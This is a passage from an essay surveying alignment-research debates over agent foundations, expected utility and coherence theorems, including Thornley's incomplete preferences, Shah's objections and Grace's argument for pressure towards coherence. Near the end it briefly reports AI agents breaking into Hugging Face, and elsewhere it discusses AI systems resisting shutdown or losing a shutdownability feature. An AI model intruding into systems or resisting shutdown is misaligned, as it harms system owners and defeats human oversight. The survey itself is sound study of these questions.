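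Ngo described the mindset as common in a community and said he was explaining his own position more than defending it, so it isn't obvious whom he was criticizing. Demski, the MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, said the description didn't fit him. He didn't believe in one true rationality or one true decision theory "out there in the world", and he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency. In 2020 he added that he would happily accept the comparison with fitness. Models of evolution typically assume that generations never overlap and that animals mate at random. Real populations don't meet these assumptions, yet the theory is mathematical and explains a great deal. He thought a better contrast was between momentum and the bystander effect, a finding from social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present.

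Demski thinks a theory of rationality would resemble the Hawk-Dove game, in that it would show how some pattern of behaviour can arise in a setting that no real system matches. This is the hypothetical-pattern reading, or perhaps a minimal-model one, and the objection that intelligence is too messy for an exact formula doesn't apply to it.

The objection does apply to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents. She didn't accept every item on Ngo's list, but she thought the broad mindset was mostly correct. She replied that fitness has a precise definition, the expected number of descendants. Real organisms are hard to describe with simple equations, she argued, because each is a rather arbitrary choice from all possible organisms. A general theory of planets can be much simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a general theory of intelligence might be simpler than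 a description of the human brain. She also pointed to computational learning theory, which includes proofs of how well certain programs will generalize from a sample of data.

Ngo answered that, as far as he knew, learning theory had played no important part in the success of deep learning. He was also unimpressed by the results an abstract theory could give. A theory of evolution implies that species evolve faster when predators are around. The corresponding result about intelligence might be that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar environments, which he thought was of little use to someone trying to make an AI system safe. Kosoy thought this was the wrong comparison because engineers are making something new, not modifying an existing animal, and someone who wanted to make a bird from scratch might well need the theory.

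Kosoy's reply makes sense for people who will design an agent from a theory. But developers of trained networks choose only the training method and the data. They don't design the resulting mechanisms, and have to study them afterwards much as a biologist studies an animal. Her argument therefore supports a theory of the training process better than it supports a theory of the trained network.

### Building on a rough theory

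Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, had a different doubt, which didn't depend on whether rationality is "real". People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code or circuits underneath, and others can build on her work without thinking about addition. This is possible only because each layer does almost exactly what it should. Suppose, for illustration, that a stack has ten layers, all of which have to work, and that each fails independently of the others. If each layer works 90% of the time, the stack works about 35% of the time. At 99.9% per layer, it works 99% of the time.

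Shah granted that a rough theory can tell us about things closely related to it. For example, anyone who understands natural selection can see why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But he doubted that people could use a rough theory to build things two or more levels above it. He expected MIRI's theories to remain rough, and he placed advanced AI at least two levels above them, since they would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce the AI. He held all this with "weak confidence".

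Demski disagreed about which ideas people can build on, noting that biologists had developed kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives, from the idea of fitness. He also thought that confidence in a system's safety could come from the kind of argument computer security experts look for, with few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Such an argument doesn't need an exact model of attackers. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system actually built, and that a rough theory won't justify them. Another participant observed that layers can make up for one another's faults. For example, a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail because its designers allowed for such failures.

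Designers can make that allowance only if they know roughly how often transistors fail. A reader of a later post argued more generally that a precise theory is valuable because it lets people calculate how much they lose by departing from it. His example came from economics, where the model of people as perfectly rational is wrong but economists can begin to estimate how wrong. He thought behavioural economics, which describes people more accurately, was partly useless because nobody could estimate its errors when many people interact.

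Shah assumed that MIRI's theories were meant to affect how people do machine learning. If so, his argument applies to the expected-utility agent as much as to AIXI, and under any reading that ends in a prediction about trained systems. It applies only partly to MIRI's stated aim of clearing up confusion. Shah agreed that people used to be confused when they said we could simply unplug a dangerous AI, and that it was important to clear this up. But that confusion was directly about advanced AI, and he thought most HRAD work dealt with matters further removed from it. Soares's account partly supports this, since he admitted that there usually isn't a simple link between one of MIRI's open problems and any particular way for AI to go wrong.

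### Three cases for the same research

By 2020 the debate had become so confusing that Issa Rice (not the philosopher of science cited earlier) tried to work out what people disagreed about. He found three possible arguments for making HRAD the top priority in alignment research.

| Case for HRAD | What the research has to produce | What a critic can deny |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing confusion | Clearer concepts, which needn't be exact | That rough ideas are enough to help align AI systems |
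| Building an agent | A theory so precise that someone could build an agent from it | That there is such a theory, or that it would help |
| Predicting any agent | A precise theory that can take any agent, including a trained network, and predict its behaviour | That there is such a theory |

The first case, which MIRI called deconfusion, hardly needs the model to represent anything. The second fits the normative-standard reading best, because the builder needs a correct account of good reasoning and just a single design that follows it. Issa Rice added that the exact theory would help people predict roughly what other agents will do, including trained ones. Using the theory this way goes beyond setting a standard and requires evidence that those agents come close to meeting it. The third case is descriptive from the start and corresponds to what Wentworth had called a theory of existing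 agents.

HRAD's supporters need only one of the three cases to hold, provided other approaches to alignment look unpromising. A critic who is also pessimistic about those approaches has to rebut all three. A critic who isn't can reject HRAD as the top priority without taking a view on ideal agents, and to that extent the dispute doesn't depend on how anyone reads a model. Dewey suspected something similar in 2017, when he wrote that his disagreement with MIRI might be about how well other kinds of alignment research would work.

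Issa Rice mostly doubted that MIRI relied on the third case, but thought some critics might believe it did. Bensinger, of MIRI, replied that the first two cases sounded "approximately right". He didn't expect anyone to have the third kind of theory in the critical period when advanced AI is new, but said he hadn't checked this with his colleagues, who held various views. Wentworth replied that he was mainly working towards the third case and expected the problem to be solvable, but he didn't think the argument for HRAD depended on it.

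Going by these replies, the argument that no theory will predict the behaviour of arbitrary AI systems is directed at a claim that Wentworth makes and Bensinger declines to make. Ngo's doubts about a formula for intelligence apply mostly to the second and third cases, and Demski had already given his own reasons for the first. Another reader objected to the division into cases, arguing that HRAD might be only one of several things people need before they can build an aligned system, and still be the most urgent one because nobody else was working on it. Then it wouldn't have to produce an agent or a prediction by itself.

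Two years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, called HRAD one of the most ambitious and controversial approaches to AI safety and listed four arguments for it: incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. The last three correspond closely to the cases in the earlier map. The first, as its name suggests, is that the research may be useful as a by-product. Even if AIXI resembled no real system, that would hardly count against this argument.

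### Theory without experiments

The dispute started again in August 2025, when trained networks were everywhere. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies agents, which exist in the real world, but almost entirely by mathematical or philosophical methods. Alex Altair writes that he can hardly think of an experiment that would help him. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He believes that decades of living among agents have given him all the data he needs and that he lacks only understanding.

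Altair compares his work to the theory of computation. Once people knew what they meant by a computer, they could prove a great deal about computers without building any. He presents Turing as someone who wanted to understand computation so that he could make better machines. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to try to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident about the history.

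An anonymous critic replied to the post that people remember the pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger number that never did, so a theory's elegance is poor evidence that it applies to anything. The critic added that computation may also have been a lucky case, since many other ideas that seem clear in everyday life have resisted every attempt to formalize them. Even a correct theorem may not matter in practice. For example, a proof that a program's running time grows slowly with the size of the problem is no help if the program takes far too long on every problem anyone has.

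The critic also pointed out that a theory of agency can be tested on existing agents. People are intelligent and partly agent-like, and so are current AI models, which are easy to question. If the theory doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI systems, which Soares himself had predicted would be a "spaghetti-code mess". People are well described as agents in some respects and badly in others. It is a question of fact which respects those are and whether they are the same for AI systems.

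Another commenter defended armchair theorizing, citing successes such as Turing's machines and Einstein's thought experiments about relativity. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only after scientists had checked them against observations and discarded the ones that failed. The two positions are compatible, because a good theory can come from an armchair and still need observations to show that it is good.

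Altair then softened his position, saying he hadn't meant that his work would never connect to reality and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched it. After more than three years, he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check. When another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory and described it as the study of idealized superintelligent systems, Altair called this a misconception. He wanted to know "what the heck is up with agency at all" and hoped for testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

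That hope is hard to reconcile with his original post. A theory of a phenomenon that existing models don't display shouldn't predict much about them. If it does make predictions about them, experiments on them are relevant, at least once the theory exists. Altair could have avoided the problem by offering his theory purely as a standard of good reasoning, but he says plainly that he is studying something in the real world. The critic's demand for evidence is therefore fair, though it may be too early to judge a theory that nobody has finished.

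Altair's appeal to a lifetime of experience is also incomplete, because his experience is mostly of people and animals. That may well be enough to work out what the word "agent" means, just as experience with human clerks could have been enough to work out what "computation" means. But whether training will produce agents in that sense depends on how training works, which he can't learn from people and animals.

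Showell then conceded that idealized superintelligence might be the method of agent foundations rather than its goal. Altair denied that even this was true of most of the field, including Demski's and Wentworth's work. Wyeth, who does reason from AIXI, had at least a loose example of a successful prediction. He had expected language models to do fairly well at Solomonoff-style prediction without special training, and they appeared to. *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a follow-up post, concludes from this discussion that it is still unsettled what agent foundations is. The argument over evidence also continues. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 includes a post whose title dismisses the call for empirical grounding as "a meaningless valley of compromise".

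### What the limit can tell us

In his 2020 exchange with Demski, Ngo revised his view of what MIRI was studying. He had thought it was how intelligence functions, but he now saw that MIRI was first trying to find out what intelligence is. People can similarly learn how electricity behaves in a circuit, by relating voltage to current and resistance, without knowing that it is a flow of electrons. He still objected to MIRI's method, because work on AIXI, logical induction and decision theory seemed to him to study what happens as intelligence increases without limit, and he doubted that the limit made sense. Biologists can say that one animal is fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything.

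He also added a note to his original essay, saying that the core disagreement is over how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. AIXI, which he had set aside in 2018, is the most obvious example of this limit.

Ngo raises two different problems. In the exchange, he doubts that a perfectly intelligent agent is a coherent idea. In the note, he asks whether a limit would be informative. We may still learn about very capable agents if the limit is incoherent, just as we can describe very large spheres although there is no infinite one. A coherent limit, meanwhile, may not be informative. AIXI is hard to dismiss as meaningless because it has an exact formula, but the endless cylinder is also well defined, and it misleads us about long ellipsoids.

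Demski partly agreed with Ngo about perfect rationality but rejected his account of agent foundations. He wrote that the field had inherited the ideal agent from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to take it apart and "drag it down to Earth". Logical induction, for instance, is about reasoners with limited computing power. He thought less of AIXI*tl*, Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, which seemed to him to force an uncomputable idea into a computable form. Ngo replied that this approach won't achieve much if the starting point is incoherent. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since people can often handle a gamble sensibly by estimating the probabilities and averaging the payoffs.

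So Demski can fairly say that he doesn't hold the limiting-case reading. But Wyeth, and Genewein and colleagues, have stated it openly, and Soares's claim that advanced systems are under pressure to correct their irrationalities also depends on what happens as capability grows. Ngo's restated question, addressed to all of them, is whether the limiting-case reading is correct, so they can't answer it by explaining which reading they meant.

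One reason for doubt comes from a conversation in Ngo's 2018 essay. Ngo told a friend he could live with some contradictions among his moral preferences. The friend replied that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he were scaled up to run on a vastly larger brain. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", as people are, and that there may be no single correct way to scale him up. If there are many ways, they needn't all lead towards a consistent agent.

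Another commenter on that essay wrote that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better", and gave the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows. The ordinary method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. A method that takes about *n*<sup>2.8</sup> steps is more complicated, and one that takes about *n*<sup>2.4</sup> is far more complicated still. AIXI can be simple because it never has to save a step. A real system under pressure to save steps might get better at its tasks while looking less and less like AIXI inside. Someone replied that a simple procedure may discover and analyse the complicated methods. In that case the simple theory would describe the search for good methods, and we would still need to know what the search finds.

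After the anonymous critic quoted Ngo's old objections with approval under Altair's post, Ngo commented there that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to rationality realism. He thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But someone can expect simple laws of intelligence and still doubt that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any limit for AIXI to be a guide to them. To remove that doubt, a defender of the limiting-case reading would have to name a property, such as consistent pursuit of one goal, and show that developers' current approaches produce it at levels of capability they could actually reach.

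## Why do coherence theorems lead to opposite conclusions?

The best-known argument that capable AI systems will pursue their goals consistently relies on coherence theorems. These theorems supposedly show that an agent will accept avoidable losses unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A sufficiently advanced system presumably won't accept avoidable losses, so it should end up acting like an expected-utility maximizer. Yudkowsky thinks the theorems support something close to this conclusion. Others who have studied them think they imply almost nothing about how an AI system will behave, and one philosopher thinks no such theorems exist.

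### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. It starts with a slice of mushroom and will pay a cent to swap its slice for one it likes better.

| Trade | Slice it now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 0 cents |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 cents |
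| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 cents |

The agent is back where it began but three cents poorer, and it will accept the same offers again. After a hundred rounds it has lost $3. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) charges for only one of the swaps, since losing one cent is enough to make the point. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, which means another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. It could have kept its original slice and its money.

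There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and any of them would stop the pump. The argument therefore requires the agent to have a ranking, but not any particular one.

Yudkowsky extends the idea from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and an orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, so no single exchange rate fits her trades.

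The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more people for less money. If he couldn't save more lives with the same budget, his spending has to fit some price per life, apart from complications when an option is too big for his budget. He may find the idea offensive and never think of a number, because the conclusion, as with the representation theorems, is about the pattern of his choices.

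A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. We offer her 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values the offer at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples.

Yudkowsky also has a money pump for people who violate Independence, based on a version of Allais's case. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin flip added beforehand, where she gets nothing if the coin lands heads. Suppose we show someone with these preferences a switch set to the sure million and tell her we are about to flip the coin. She pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million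 gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another cent to move it back. Either way, she ends up with less than if she had left the switch alone.

This works only on someone who doesn't plan ahead. If she foresaw that she would move the switch back, she wouldn't pay to move it. If she could commit to leaving it alone after the flip, she would pay once and get the gamble she wanted.

### What Yudkowsky concludes

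In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and acknowledges that none of this is a proof. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, which he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. He is persuaded partly because many different theorems seem to lead to expected utility and no rival theory has anything comparable.

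He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" to two questions. The first is normative and concerns what framework people should use to check whether their own decisions make sense. The second is predictive and concerns what a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence might look like to us by default, "at least approximately".

He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, even for a very capable machine. But he adds that if we can't see the machine making mistakes, it must look coherent to us. Suppose a trading program loses a little money through a circle of ten thousand trades that no human could trace. We can't predict or exploit the loss, so we may as well think of the program as having consistent preferences.

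This claim is weaker than saying the machine is coherent, because it depends on how much observers can see. It is plausible for a trading program, which we know is supposed to make money. If we didn't know what a machine was trying to do, we might not be able to tell its mistakes from its successes, and then we couldn't conclude much from failing to spot any mistakes.

### The assumption that nobody derived

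Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the results that people in AI safety had cited as coherence theorems. None of them proves that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility. | Any connection between violating the conditions and losing something |
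| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. | Any constraint on the agent's preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions work like probabilities. | Losses and preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Any policy that isn't dominated maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

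Wald's theorem comes closest, but it starts from an agent whose preferences already satisfy Completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but Thornley points out that it can lack a preference without being indifferent. If somebody is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, she will take whichever pot we add a dollar to. But somebody who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it makes her preferences incomplete. No utility function fits them, because the album would have to be exactly as valuable as the egg both with the dollar and without it.

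Philosophers have a money pump for this case too. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and swaps it for B, which it doesn't consider worse. Then it swaps B for A-minus, which it doesn't consider worse than B either, and ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

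But the agent didn't have to make both swaps. It can protect itself by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A-minus and keeps the album. It can follow this rule without filling the gap in its preferences.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. Suppose it can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of them isn't worse than A. The rule could make it act against its preferences if it preferred B to C but had to take C because B was worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would never have moved on.

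The gap affects the other conditions too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money pumps for every condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but his pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. Thornley argues that a system can avoid dominated strategies without being an expected-utility agent. He doesn't claim that AI systems will have incomplete preferences.

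### Is a theorem with assumptions still a theorem?

Several readers objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. It would be strange to say that Arrow hadn't proved a theorem about voting just because those conditions don't always hold.

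Another reader answered that we should check the conditions before forecasting that an important election will go badly. Approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable, may work much better than Arrow's theorem suggests. Thornley replied that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked, but that the argument about AI still relied on a theorem nobody had proved. So the comparison with Arrow is a good objection to the title but doesn't fix the argument about AI.

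The alignment researcher Rohin Shah responded with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it. If it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. This is a real theorem that starts from the absence of a money pump, but it rules out only circular preferences. As Shah noted, it also assumes Completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Shah and Thornley eventually agreed about what the theorems prove, but disagreed about whether other people had made a serious mistake.

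Gustafsson defended his money pump by attacking Thornley's rule. He argued that when the agent is choosing between the album and the egg alone, the egg with a dollar is no longer available. Neither remaining option is worse than the other, so the agent has no reason to refuse the egg just because it could have had the egg with a dollar earlier. Thornley was prepared to grant this. He said he was arguing about what advanced AI systems might do, and such a system might follow the rule whether or not it had a reason to. Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, so even if it refutes the rule as a standard of choice, it doesn't show that machines won't follow it.

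Other readers suspected that an agent following the rule would gradually complete its preferences. Once it has given up A for B, it acts as if it prefers B to A-minus. Thornley agreed that this would happen once the agent had turned down a sufficiently wide range of options, but said that might take a very long time or never happen.

### A reason to fill the gaps

Wentworth once wrote that there was nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, but Soares convinced him otherwise. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with a co-author, argues that a system with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. In its example, two people, John and David, have to share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

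| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If nobody offers them pepperoni while they have mushroom, they can get stuck with mushroom, though both prefer pepperoni. So they sign a contract, each giving up his veto with a certain probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they still get anchovy as often as before. Suppose they previously ended up with mushroom 40% of the time and each of the other toppings 30%. The contract might lower mushroom to 30% and raise pepperoni to 40%. Each of them gains 0.1 units of utility on average, and repeated contracts like this would leave the pair with complete preferences.

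Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the pair has this problem only because each of them vetoes every swap he dislikes, without looking ahead. He proposed that an agent should instead avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. A pair following this policy would accept anchovy whenever they knew they could swap it for pepperoni next, so they wouldn't need a contract.

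If the agent doesn't know about the later trade, it may miss an opportunity without realizing it, and so face no pressure to change. A designer who could see further ahead might complete the agent's preferences on its behalf. Thornley called this a "cool result" but thought it was a different claim from the usual one, that advanced agents will become coherent by themselves. Completing the preferences doesn't always help. If choosing A leads to a missed opportunity in half of all cases and choosing B does in the other half, committing the agent to either one in advance leaves its chance of missing out at 50%.

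Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the real world. He also noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers to keep its incomplete preferences. Thornley extended his policy to uncertain trades by treating them as lotteries, and another researcher later reported supporting results that hold regardless of the tree's size or complexity. But Thornley accepted that the agent's indifference to completing its preferences remains a problem. He hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down, and an agent that is indifferent to losing this safety feature may well lose it.

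Thornley has the stronger argument about what theorists have proved. Wentworth and his co-author present their argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and it is about what systems have an incentive to become. That incentive might still matter in practice.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 Shah raised an objection that would apply even if every agent had complete preferences. For a robot that only twitches, we can invent a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot actually does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. The robot maximizes this function perfectly. We could do the same for any other behaviour, so knowing that a system maximizes some utility function doesn't help us predict whether it will gather resources, resist being switched off or only twitch.

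Paying to end up where you started can be coherent if utility depends on the whole history of the world instead of just on how things turn out. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She has spent money to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted a trip to Paris.

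Shah later gave another reason to doubt that the theorems alone could show that AI is dangerous. In a world without chance, an AI system that can predict everything exactly has no use for probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies little more than that if the system chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. It would be very surprising if that were enough to make the system a threat to humanity. Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but for other reasons.

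*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Wentworth tried to supply that connection by arguing that the theorems are trivial only if we choose a trivial notion of resources or outcomes. For example, a bacterium has a limited supply of energy, so if we count energy as a resource, whether the bacterium wastes any is a nontrivial question. Shah agreed with this point. He had been criticizing people who conclude that a system is dangerous from its intelligence alone, and he and Wentworth found that their views were mostly the same.

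A reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. On this reading, the theorems can't show that AI systems will have goals, because they assume it. In a list of changes to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critic of Yudkowsky similarly mentions having learned of "a more positive way to interpret" his use of coherence arguments.

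Yudkowsky returned to Shah's post in 2026 and wrote that it missed how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning usually grades a system on later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles get low scores. This kind of training would remove even a consistent preference for going in circles. As evidence, he cited the AI agents that had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought a less coherent system could not have done this.

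Another participant replied that this argument has two parts. Its proponents must first show that an AI system will care mainly about outcomes, and only then does it follow that a very competent one will act like an expected-utility agent. He expected future systems to care mainly about outcomes, but thought Yudkowsky had often assumed this without argument. His example was a pretend stock market for unruly teenagers who don't care how much fake money they end up with but love to make a price read 666. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone answered that the pranksters would soon run out of money and leave the market to more coherent traders. That seems right if money limits what players can do and at least some of them want to keep it, but those conditions depend on the particular market, and no theorem guarantees them.

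### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that this matters less than Shah suggests because we want to know which behaviour is likely. A twitching robot is possible, but that doesn't make it probable. Grace also argues that an agent can be internally incoherent even when we could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

An AI system whose preferences conflict may revise them, and then its behaviour will change. As an analogy, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily chatting, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

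Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with extra morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Although we could say the assistant wanted this sequence of purchases, if it really wants to get its user a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and a rival assistant that wastes less may replace it.

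She expects such changes to make a system a less wasteful version of itself. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure in between. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of purchases. She thinks pressure towards coherence is generally also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, because a system that no longer works against itself changes the world more effectively.

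Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure in that direction is. People still violate the Independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although engineers sometimes achieve quickly what evolution did slowly or not at all. The pressure also exists only if something inside the system works like a preference, or if makers or competitors correct the system. Her argument is the most useful one here for understanding trained networks, because she identifies what we would have to measure.

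### The conclusions sorted by reading

These writers draw different conclusions from the theorems partly because they are asking about different things.

| Conclusion | Reading | What it needs besides the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| An existing system roughly maximizes expected utility, as Wentworth believes of bacteria. | Approximate description | A specification of what the system values or uses up, and evidence that it wastes little |
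| Systems will look more like expected-utility agents as they become more capable, as Yudkowsky expects and Grace thinks somewhat likely. | Limiting case | A process that removes incoherence, and evidence that it is strong enough |
| A rational agent maximizes expected utility, as Gustafsson argues. | Normative standard | An argument that it is irrational to violate any of the conditions, including Completeness |

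Shah's objection is serious for anyone who wants to predict behaviour, because a utility function over histories allows any behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to the normative standard, because a standard of consistency needn't specify what an agent should want. Grace's uncertainty about the strength of the pressure matters a great deal on the limiting-case reading but is irrelevant to whether a choice is rational. Consistent preferences might take so much computation that the model describes today's systems badly, but it could still be a good standard, or a good account of what systems approach when computation becomes abundant.

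Thornley's objection is the same on every reading, because it is about what theorists have proved. The cited theorems don't derive complete preferences from the avoidance of dominated strategies, so completeness needs separate support, and the reading determines what kind. Somebody who uses the model to describe an existing system has to check that the system's preferences are complete. Somebody who expects systems to approach the ideal has to explain why they would fill the gaps in their preferences, as Wentworth and his co-author try to do. Somebody who offers the model as a standard has to argue that rational agents don't have such gaps, as Gustafsson does.

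### Does expected utility theory have to predict anything?

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky held a long written debate about how hard alignment is, much of it about the status of expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought that people who properly understood utility would see why it had to apply to powerful AI systems. He suspected that gaining this understanding would take "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", such as taking many choices that seem to violate the theory and working out how to pump money from whoever makes them. Ngo wanted to know what the theory had correctly predicted in advance.

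In the discussion that followed, Wentworth made some predictions about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical, X, into another, Y, and back, because it sometimes has too much X and sometimes too much Y. If converting X to Y and back uses up energy, the bacterium should shut down one of the two reactions, depending on which chemical is scarce. More generally, we should be able to give every chemical in the cell a value at a given moment, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable ingredients into less valuable products.

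Those predictions need only utility. To bring in probability, Wentworth considered reserves that an organism stores for later, such as fat. Suppose a reserve of fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, and the organism treats it as worth 4. It is acting as if the chance of famine were 25%, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. If another reserve is worth 6 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, the organism should treat it as worth 3. If it treated that reserve as worth 5, it would be using a different chance of famine for each reserve, and it could do better by storing more of one and less of the other.

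Wentworth hadn't seen any experiments that tested this, so these were advance predictions. He expected occasional exceptions, such as cells burning energy to keep a chemical at a steady level or to be able to react quickly. In those cases, he expected biologists to find that the apparent waste was useful. One reader worried that this made the theory impossible to refute. Wentworth answered that it was a further prediction, and that if biologists looked and found no hidden benefit, it would be a "very big strike" against the theory.

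Other participants thought Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. One compared expected utility theory to thermodynamics. He said that if somebody showed him an engine that seemed to beat the Carnot limit, he would look for a hidden energy source before doubting thermodynamics. Another said that critics should identify a specific difference between AI systems and the agents the theory covers, and explain why it matters.

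Ngo replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed deep theories connecting advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution, and he argued that we shouldn't believe such theories just because nobody has refuted them. He accepted expected utility theory as a useful lens, but he thought Yudkowsky's argument needed it to be "something much more fundamental", which Yudkowsky hadn't shown.

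Different readings don't fully explain this disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Ngo were both asking whether the theory tells us what future AI systems will be like. If Yudkowsky had offered it only as a standard of good choice, Ngo's demand for predictions would have been misplaced. Yudkowsky gave addition as another example of a deep theory. No experiment could show that two and two make five, but experiments can show that two litres of water and two litres of alcohol make less than four litres of mixture, so we still have to find out where addition applies. Wentworth's predictions are a good test of whether the theory applies to cells. If they came true, they would support the claim that long selection produces efficient users of resources, but we would still have to ask whether training does the same and what the trained system uses its resources for.

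The same disagreement came up more recently in a LessWrong discussion of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. When somebody asked whether there was a better theory of rational agents, a critic answered that the lack of a rival is no reason to trust a theory. He could see how an observation might show that a particular agent violates the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, but not how one could count against the framework itself. A defender said that the theory had made many accurate predictions in game theory and microeconomics, and was asked to name three.

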